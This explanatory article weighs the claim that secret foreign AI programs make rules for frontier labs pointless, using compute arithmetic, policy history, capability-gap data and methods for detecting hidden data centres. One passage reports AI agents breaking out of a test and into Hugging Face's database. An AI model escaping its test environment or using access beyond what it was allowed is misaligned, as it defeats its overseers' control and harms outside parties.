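# The argument that secret foreign programs make regulating AI labs pointless

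## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

The secret-program argument is that regulating a country's own artificial intelligence (AI) companies is pointless because a foreign government or an intelligence agency will go on building the same technology in secret. On this view, the rules would slow down the companies that obey them, but the secret programs would still create the danger. A related argument, made more publicly and without the claim of secrecy, is that China will overtake the United States if American companies ease off. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that the Trump administration had given the race with China as its reason for rejecting calls to slow down, which by then were coming from the heads of the AI companies.

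### Labs, compute and lab rules

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a series of actions on a computer. Engineers start with random weights. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for finishing tasks, such as repairing software. The whole computation is called a training run.

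As a rule of thumb, the text-guessing stage takes $C \approx 6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. The six is the sum of about two operations per weight to guess each token and about four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A single chip doing $10^{15}$ operations a second would need ten years for that. A run a thousand times larger, which labs have since done, takes ten thousand chip-years, or forty thousand chips working for three months. Labs pay for this because bigger runs have fairly reliably produced more capable models. The specialised chips and the time on them are called compute.

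Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training one. The weights are a file, and whoever copies the file has the model. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and cheaply gain part of the stronger model's ability. A hidden program could therefore get close to the frontier without paying for a frontier-scale training run, and any estimate of what it could do has to allow for that.

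Lab rules are laws or binding commitments that apply to frontier labs. The mildest are transparency rules, which require disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection but leave labs free to build what they like. The strictest require a slowdown, in which labs deliberately make their models more capable at a slower pace. In a pause, labs stop making their models more capable altogether. American politicians usually call a pause imposed by law a "moratorium". Supporters of lab rules worry about dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

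A secret program is an effort to build advanced AI that a government runs or directs while hiding from outsiders that the effort exists or how advanced it is. A publicly known state laboratory is still a secret program if nobody outside knows how good its models are.

### Four premises

In an online discussion of AI regulation, one commenter called any rules "clearly pointless" without worldwide policing. China, and after it Russia, Iran and perhaps North Korea, would continue the work "in hidden or even mobile facilities" whatever they promised. The commenter thought only a credible nuclear threat or an airtight blockade could force these countries to admit inspectors, and that no elected politician would go that far. The commenter, who was no friend of the industry, also saw human extinction as a real danger and hoped for a frightening but survivable accident that would make governments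 take it seriously.

Another commenter, who had lived in Putin's Russia for more than ten years, expected the Russian military to continue its own AI work in secret even if the government signed a treaty and enforced it on Russian companies.

To get from remarks like these to the conclusion that lab rules are pointless, four things have to be true:

1. A rival runs, or would run, an advanced AI program out of sight.
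2. That program is near the labs' level, or would pass them if they slowed.
3. Lab rules slow the labs enough to matter.
4. The harms that the rules aim at would then come from the secret program anyway.

People who make this argument tend to defend premise 1 and take the others for granted. But premise 1 alone shows little, because a secret program can be too weak to matter. The commenter who expected the Russian military to cheat also thought Russia was far behind the United States and China, and guessed that it might need up to five years to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

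Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the word "rules" covers so much. A duty to publish a safety plan and a ban on large training runs are both rules for labs, but they can hardly slow the labs equally. If a rule barely slows the labs, a rival gains almost nothing from it, whether or not the rival's program is secret.

According to premise 4, a harm prevented here will happen abroad instead. That is plausible for some harms, since a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is as dangerous in one country as in another. It is much less plausible for accidents inside the labs. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, recounts how OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that prevented that break-in would have prevented it regardless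 of any secret foreign program.

Because the conclusion needs all four premises, it is less certain than any of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance. The premises can also be true to different degrees. If a rival is somewhat behind and the rules slow the labs a little, the rules reduce the danger by less than their drafters hoped, which is a reason to design them carefully but doesn't make them pointless.

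A defender can fairly answer that 24% is plenty if the outcome is bad enough. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, takes roughly this line about China. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quotes him as warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. But with this answer, the argument no longer shows that rules achieve nothing. It becomes a comparison between the risk of being overtaken and the harm that unregulated labs might do, and somebody has to estimate both.

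### A rival in the open, a rival in hiding, an agency already ahead

People who cite a foreign program may mean quite different things, and evidence relevant to one meaning can be useless for another.

In the open-rival version, the rival keeps going in plain view. Nobody needs to allege a secret, since Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports an interview in which Bessent put the best Chinese models at "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a narrower gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The two figures need not conflict, and neither measures the American lead in time, which is what a slowdown would use up. This version doesn't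 need premise 1, and outsiders can check premise 2.

The hidden-rival version is the secret-program argument proper. Here the rival claims to have slowed down, or signs an agreement to do so, but continues in secret. The secrecy blocks the natural reply to the open-rival version, which is that if both countries fear the other will keep going, they should slow down together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of the technology, made that reply when he called for "mutual slowing" by the United States and China, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Such a deal is worth little if each side expects the other to cheat undetected. The hidden-rival version therefore depends on the difficulty of verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping a rule or agreement.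 If inspectors or satellites could find a large training run, the argument would lose most of its force.

In the agency version, an intelligence service, either foreign or the speaker's own, already has better models than any lab. If this were true, rules could not make the labs lose their lead, because they would not have one. A legislature can also pass laws for its own agencies, so anyone who believes that an American agency is secretly ahead has a reason to extend the rules to that agency and no obvious reason to drop them for the labs.

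Public figures overwhelmingly make the open-rival version of the argument, while the hidden-rival version turns up in discussions like the one with the two commenters. None of the American leaders who responded to the labs in September 2026 alleged a secret program, foreign or domestic, in the remarks that major news organisations reported.

### From the 2023 pause letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People already commonly responded to such proposals by pointing to China. That spring a Microsoft executive told a reporter from Vox, an American news site, "I don't believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had decided to, and compared the situation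 to the Cold War competition with Russia.

Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, a newsletter essay from that April, raised two objections to the executive's remark. One came from the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who had noted that China's newly published AI rules were far more restrictive than anything under discussion in the United States or Europe. The other was that the argument also works in the opposite direction, because America would lose if it rushed ahead and fell into disorder while China stayed stable. Klein's observation turned out to be a poor guide to China's speed, since Chinese companies have drawn close to the American labs despite Beijing's rules, but it does count against the belief that rules on companies must cripple them. The essay also granted that a government so worried about control would probably advance AI in its own research laboratories, which is the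 closest the exchange came to discussing a secret program.

In 2025 speakers again used the open-rival version of the argument, this time against ordinary legislation rather than a pause. In May the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back against China. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, again citing the AI race.

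By June 2026, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) gives a day-by-day account of a week in September. Coxon announced his resignation on the 8th. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for a slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, agreed within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the essay by that evening.

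Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN the same day that under a moratorium "China will overlap us", and on the 15th he said that the country would "lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, made the same case against slowing down jointly with Beijing, which it described as "ceding the American edge".

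David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, responded differently. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". NPR quotes him as telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and he suggested that they were partly motivated by fear of lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. The published extracts from his post do not mention China. Bessent also left the decision to the companies. The labs "can slow down any time they want to", he said in a television interview that Pringle quotes, and he refused to shield them from liability. When Axios asked him in October about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down."

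Johnson rejected a moratorium on account of China, yet said in the same remarks that companies which wanted to slow down should do so. These positions are in tension. If a slowdown lets China pass, a voluntary one would too, because a lab that stops for six months by choice loses as much time as one that stops by law. The positions can be reconciled, since a company can start again the day a strong Chinese model appears, while Congress may take a year to repeal a law. Johnson also doubted that Congress knew enough to write the law, and told CNN that the companies had no consensus on what the guardrails should be (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Both are objections to clumsy legislation and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

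Johnson's argument was also narrower than the claim that lab rules are pointless. He is the most senior member of Congress to invoke China, and he did so to oppose a moratorium. In the same remarks, reported by Reuters, he endorsed milder rules, asking for independent auditors and transparency from developers.

Qi, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei himself told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Qi interviewed, had the same suspicion of American companies, predicting that none would really slow down because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Chinese state media have an interest in promoting that view, but it is the same argument with the countries swapped, and a Chinese official who believed it would have the same reason to reject rules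 at home.

Meanwhile, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed at the White House in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Both facts appear in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on a speech that Bessent gave in November. The system requires very little trust because neither side has to stop anything or let the other look inside a data centre, so the agreement is almost no evidence of whether either would honour a slowdown.

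### What would count against the claim

Nobody can disprove an invisible program by looking and finding nothing. That protection has a price, however, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose that someone starts with a probability $p$ that a rival has a secret program at the frontier, and that a search would find such a program, if it existed, with probability $d$. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should be

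$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, the probability falls to about 0.17. With $d = 0$, meaning the program leaves no trace, it stays at 0.5 indefinitely. But then no observation can have supported the 0.5 either, so the believer must defend it on other grounds, such as the rival's motives or its record of keeping promises, which can be disputed.

It is more useful to ask what a secret program would consume and what it would make its owners do. They would have to get tens of thousands of chips, and the power to run them, from somewhere. Good evidence that outsiders can track both would weaken premise 1, while the discovery of one large undeclared data centre would immediately strengthen it.

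Premise 2 would be weaker if the suspected government acted as though it had nothing better than the public models. Bessent has offered some evidence of this, probably unintentionally. He told Axios that Chinese leaders "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" until incidents such as one in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Leaders who already had a stronger secret model should have been harder to surprise. But this is one American official's impression of a negotiating partner, and a government hiding such a model might want to seem surprised.

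If labs keep up their pace under existing rules, that would be evidence against premise 3. Evidence against premise 4 would be harms that began inside the labs, as the Hugging Face break-in did, and that a rule could have stopped there.

The agency version is the hardest to test, but its domestic form makes at least one prediction. An American government that was secretly ahead of the labs would have little need to buy from them. Yet the US military was a customer of Anthropic in the winter before Amodei's essay. The two fell out, as the Free Beacon's editors recall, over who should decide how the armed forces could use the company's models. The military's purchases do not rule out a hidden agency program, because governments do buy things as cover and one department may not know what another has. But they are some evidence against the view that such a program is far ahead of the labs.

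## What evidence is there that secret programs exist, and that they are ahead?

The Chinese government openly funds research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. It has also kept at least one large technology project secret for years. But nobody has published evidence that it has a hidden AI program as good as the American labs, let alone one that is ahead of them. People who believe in such a program mostly infer it from China's ambition and secrecy, and China's shortage of chips weakens that inference.

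### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made its top annual recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

A freelance journalist searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence to support Helberg's remark and found almost none. The commissioners mentioned AGI only a few times, always when recommending the American program. They did describe China's wish to lead the world in AI, but a country can want the biggest AI industry without trying to build AGI. They also referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called the company OpenAI "a closed model".

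One reader thought this criticism was badly flawed. The reader argued that the slips were irrelevant, and so was the 2017 Chinese plan the journalist had cited, because almost everyone has changed their mind about AI since then and a private decision to race would be recent. The journalist replied that the commission's failure to find evidence for the race was fairly convincing evidence against it. It is some evidence, because the commissioners had every reason to print whatever they could, but a public report could not have included classified evidence.

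The commission was more cautious about who was ahead. Its *2024 Executive Summary* gives the United States the lead in most of the ingredients of AI, but notes that China has progressed rapidly and had some success in working around export controls. The commissioners also asked for a classified review of whether US intelligence could still spot Chinese preparations for war, now that Beijing publishes less information. They had oil stocks and factory conversions in mind, not AI, but an intelligence service that might miss a change in oil stocks might also miss a research project.

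### What Chinese scientists publish

William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already done the kind of search that the commission's report lacks. Hannas had been the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources. In 2023 the team listed about a dozen areas in which AI fell short of people, such as commonsense reasoning and learning from a few examples. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers on these topics that scientists in China published from 2018 to 2022. An expert picked out the most interesting papers, and the team then looked for other work by the same scientists.

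The team selected 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors and concluded that China's stated aim of building general AI was genuine. The papers are good evidence of interest, but their number means little by itself. The team chose them for their topic and excluded thousands on subjects such as self-driving cars, so the collection cannot show what share of Chinese research aims at general AI. The team also didn't run the same search on American papers, which would surely have produced a long list too. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were not a particular focus.

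More importantly, these scientists published their work. The CSET team warned that countries seldom share strategic research, so publications may not give the full picture. That is a fair warning, and it means the team's study cannot rule out a hidden program, but the study provides no evidence of one.

The clearest case of a state-backed AGI effort is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020. According to CSET's study of the institute, it recruited some 30 leading scientists who had trained at American and British universities. Its head, Zhu Songchun, ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. He has told senior officials that the project matters as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

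BIGAI avoids the very large language models that American labs build. Its researchers instead pursue an approach they call "small data, big task", which draws on the study of the brain. If this approach succeeded, it might need far less compute than a frontier training run, which would make a secret program easier to hide. But so far, the models that top the public rankings in both the United States and China are large language models.

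Later studies describe a mixture of the two approaches. After the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American observers, CSET researchers found that large models still received a significant share of China's AI investment. Meanwhile, the top state-funded institutes were testing alternatives in Wuhan, where AI systems learn by acting in real surroundings. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, makes a stronger claim in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), calling AGI a top-priority project of an increasingly centralised planning system.

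The Jamestown argument rests partly on a phrase in the 2017 plan that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. CSET's researchers translate the Chinese term both ways. Even if the stronger reading is right, the phrase describes a priority that outsiders traced through public documents. The Chinese military also discusses AGI in print. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared in the armed forces' own newspaper.

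### A military complex and a chip machine

The most specific suggestion of a hidden site comes from *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He starts from Financial Times reporting on a high-security military complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing, with signs of underground construction. He argues that a command centre would explain the guards and secrecy, and so provide cover for a data centre, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. One big site would also suit AI training better than several small ones, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows them down.

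Webster himself writes that "there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, and calls his search preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a government committed to a covert program would hide the evidence, which is true but would apply equally to any guarded site in China.

His size comparison is also misleading. He says the complex is far bigger than the 92-acre campus that Meta, the owner of Facebook, plans in Louisiana. But 92 acres is the floor area of the buildings Meta announced, four million square feet. The site itself covers about 2,250 acres, more land than the complex. China has plenty of land, and a hidden program would have far more trouble getting chips.

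There is much better evidence for a secret project to make those chips. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen where engineers built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the tiny circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Former ASML engineers took apart and copied its technology. Some worked under false names, with matching identity cards, and recognised old colleagues doing the same.

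China's secret work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, used to make advanced chips, supports the suspicion that Beijing hides important programs. The wider effort had been running for six years and involved thousands of engineers, many of them through Huawei. The team finished a prototype machine in early 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until that December. In April, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, but the prototype's light source was already working when he said this.

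But the same case counts against a hidden lead in AI. The machine had not yet made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government's target was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. The secret project in Shenzhen was an attempt to catch up, because China could not buy the machines that make the best AI chips. Two people with knowledge of the project also talked to reporters years before it was due to succeed.

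### What the US intelligence agencies report

The U.S. Intelligence Community's public *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) describes the United States as the leader in AI and China as "the most capable competitor in the AI space." It expects China to try to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, citing China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, among other reasons. The passages on AI, cyberattacks and China do not mention a secret AI program, though U.S. intelligence agencies might not disclose one if they knew of it.

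In the same document, the agencies judge that China "probably possesses" chemical and biological weapons capabilities, and they accuse Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Since they are willing to discuss other hidden programs publicly, their silence about secret AI programs is some evidence against such programs, though not much. Suppose the agencies had a 50% chance of discovering a secret Chinese program at the frontier if one existed, and a 50% chance of mentioning it publicly if they found it. The public would then have a 25% chance of hearing about it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a program existed should now lower that to about 43%.

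A reader who trusts the agencies more can choose higher numbers. But the assessment's foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", and the public version was not meant to be complete.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Outsiders can't test a secret model, so estimates have to start from public ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It combines each model's results on many tests into a single score and tracks the best American and Chinese scores over time. A Chinese model's lag is roughly the time since American models reached the same score. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

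The score uses a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A lead of $\Delta$ points therefore multiplies the odds by

$$10^{\Delta/400}.$$

If one model solves half the tasks of some kind, a model 200 points ahead should solve about 76% of them. The same gap in points is a shorter lag in months when American scores are rising faster.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated a smaller gap. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that the institute found leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed American ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had estimated a gap of six to ten months.

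In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Kimi also cost 40% less.

The gap reappeared on harder tasks. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi in none. The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi did complete the whole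 attack in one of its ten attempts.

These tests were preliminary and covered only one kind of skill, and both institutes belong to governments with an interest in the results. The institutes also switched off safeguards on the American models to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Even so, a popularity vote is a poor measure of which country could build the more dangerous system.

The narrowing of the US lead over China in AI looks more dramatic in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These gaps shrink partly because test scores have a ceiling. If one model gets 95% of a test right and another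 98%, they are three points apart, but the first makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

By late November, news about the Chinese companies had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that they might fall as much as nine months behind American labs. That is a forecast, and the latest measurements still suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months in general ability, perhaps more on the hardest tasks. These measurements compare released models, but American labs also have stronger models that they have not released.

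To lead the world, a secret Chinese program would have to be ahead of the best public Chinese company by more than that company trails the world's leading lab. A smaller lead would bring the program close to the leading lab, and that could be enough for the secret-program argument, since the regulated labs would be slowing down.

### Chips, money and researchers

A secret Chinese program would draw on the same national supply of chips as China's AI companies, which do not have enough. In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese firms' access to data centres abroad. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and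 distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes delays to GLM-5.5, a model from another company, Z.ai. If China had tens of thousands of spare frontier chips at home, its best companies would not depend so heavily on chips abroad.

The American restrictions that cut the companies off from chips are public, and they are an obvious explanation for the delayed releases. The delays are therefore weak evidence that the government is taking chips for itself and leaving the companies short, although it could do so.

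A secret program with 8,000 chips would need 15 months for a training run that takes a lab with 40,000 chips three months, and by then the labs would have newer models. Better methods can make up part of the difference. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts attribute some of China's recent progress to efficiency. A secret program could also use everyone else's published methods while keeping its own secret. But it would need to be about five times as efficient as the labs to finish the same run in three months, and the labs are looking for such savings too.

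Money is less of an obstacle than chips. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026), while CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Chinese companies cannot match American spending out of their sales, but their government could pay for a very expensive program if it wanted to. It cannot easily buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell it, although smugglers supply some.

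A secret program could probably find enough people too. The CSET team's 2,000 authors are only part of the field, and the Shenzhen project attracted engineers from abroad with signing bonuses that started at three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). But the best-known builders of large models work at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a secret program would have to hire them away or do without them.

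That leaves copying. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and Chinese engineers' use of American models. Stealing model weights is the most plausible way for a secret program to reach the frontier, because a state program could be better placed than a company to steal them, and a successful theft would bring it level with the stolen model overnight.

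Getting past the frontier is harder, because the thieves would have to train a better model themselves, with fewer chips. A slowdown in the United States would also affect a program that relies on copying, since it would have fewer improvements to copy. For that reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer think the useful question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down, which can't be determined from today's lag in months.

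### Could an intelligence agency already be ahead?

Comparisons with Chinese companies can't show whether an American agency has secretly overtaken the labs. The obvious candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Press reports describe it as relying on Anthropic's models and engineers, which counts against a hidden lead for the same reason that the military's purchases from Anthropic do.

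The reports leave some room for doubt, because the NSA might train a commercial model further on classified material, which would make it better than the public version at certain tasks. A hidden American lead is quite likely to take this form, but it would depend on the labs, so rules that slowed them down would slow the agency's version too.

Cryptography is a sharper test, because it is the NSA's own specialty. On 5 December 2026, the two companies announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the announcement, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move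 to newer standards, which the companies say are unaffected. Britain's cyber agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported that month in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

If the NSA had possessed AI far ahead of the labs, it would very likely have used it to attack codes and found these weaknesses earlier. The sequence of events suggests that it learned of them from the companies. But an agency that already knew might have acted the same way, quietly exploiting the weaknesses for years and then hurrying to protect American networks once two companies had found them and others might follow. Agencies do keep such secrets. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure connections online, in the early 1970s, and their employer admitted it only in 1997.

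The British confirmation is stronger evidence than silence that officials did not already know of the weaknesses, because officials hiding earlier knowledge could have called the finding valid without calling it new. But "new" might still mean new to the public. Even if the NSA did know, it employs many mathematicians, who could have found the weaknesses without advanced AI.

The episode also reveals nothing about China. Two companies reached their results separately, so a third group with equally strong models could probably do the same. A Chinese agency that had done so would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the companies and the British officials might not know.

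## Could a program at the frontier stay hidden?

A government could probably hide a small AI program for years. Hiding one big enough to keep up with the leading labs would be much harder, because it needs equipment that other people make, ship and power. Outsiders' chances of finding a program depend mostly on its size, but they couldn't be sure of finding even a large one.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, gives three reasons for monitoring compute rather than data or algorithms. First, frontier labs need compute, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Second, it takes up large buildings that outsiders can find. Third, governments can block access to chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

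### What 100,000 chips would take

Analysts measure compute in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and count a newer chip as several "H100-equivalents". In mid-2024 the leading AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The leading data centre in 2026 has about 14 times as many. So 100,000 H100s is a low estimate of what a secret program would need to match the labs, and a bigger program would generally be easier to find.

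The chips would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each, a common price when the H100 was new. A purchase of that size leaves invoices, bank transfers and customs records. Few companies can supply such chips, either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. (A GPU is the type of chip that the H100 belongs to.)

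The number of chips determines the power. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, note that an Nvidia server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts. The program would need 12,500 of these servers, which gives

$$12{,}500 \times 10.2\ \text{kW} = 127{,}500\ \text{kW} \approx 130\ \text{megawatts (MW)}.$$

The site would draw about 130 MW before counting cooling and other equipment, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Epoch AI estimates that these typically add 20% to 50%, so the site would need roughly 155 to 195 MW. Somebody has to build the power line or power station, and the engineers who connect it will know that the site exists.

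A data centre of this kind covers as much ground as several football pitches. Pilz and Heim put the cost of a campus above 100 MW at up to $1 billion, excluding chips. Its builders have to clear land, pour concrete and install rows of cooling machines. The spending, about $4 billion in total, is probably the hardest part of the project to detect, except for payments to foreign suppliers.

The program would also need people. Researchers who drafted a model treaty on AI estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred probably matter most. Colleagues would notice if many of these few hundred stopped publishing or left for jobs they couldn't discuss. The program would need construction workers, electricians and technicians too, who would be more numerous and less closely tied to it.

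### Why power alone does not identify an AI site

A load of 130 MW is small beside the biggest AI sites. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Musk's company, at 1,246 MW for the computers alone. The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue have a combined capacity of 15,700 MW, and the smallest are below 50 MW.

Many other places use as much power as the example. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 110 to 225 data centres above 100 MW and another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 MW. Most data centres store files, run websites or process payments. In 2024, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, according to figures cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Aluminium smelters and other heavy industry also draw this much power.

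Suppose a country has 200 sites with loads like this, and one of them houses a secret AI program. A test that always recognises the AI site and wrongly flags only 5% of the others would produce about 11 suspects, ten of them false positives. Power data can shorten the list, but an analyst needs other evidence to pick out the right site.

### What each means of detection can find

Satellites can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation's staff use free, low-resolution images to see when builders clear land and finish roofs. They then buy sharper images, at 30 centimetres or less per pixel, and count the cooling units and fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the staff can estimate the power inside from the amount of cooling.

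Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single test, in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Data centres above 10 MW tend to have cooling towers, which stand out on a small building because only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have one. At about 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or a hotel.

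But the owners of the sites in that sample were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would find it "difficult" to conceal a site with 100,000 H100s, but that nobody could rule it out. A site's absence from a public catalogue is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In the 2025 figures they cite, Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, because it had looked only for large sites that were easy to confirm.

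Sales records cover far more of the chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough, high ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, ten times the size of the example.

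A program with 100,000 H100s would use about 9% of all the chips attributed to China. The country's best AI companies are delaying models because they lack compute, so China could divert that many chips, but the companies would notice the loss.

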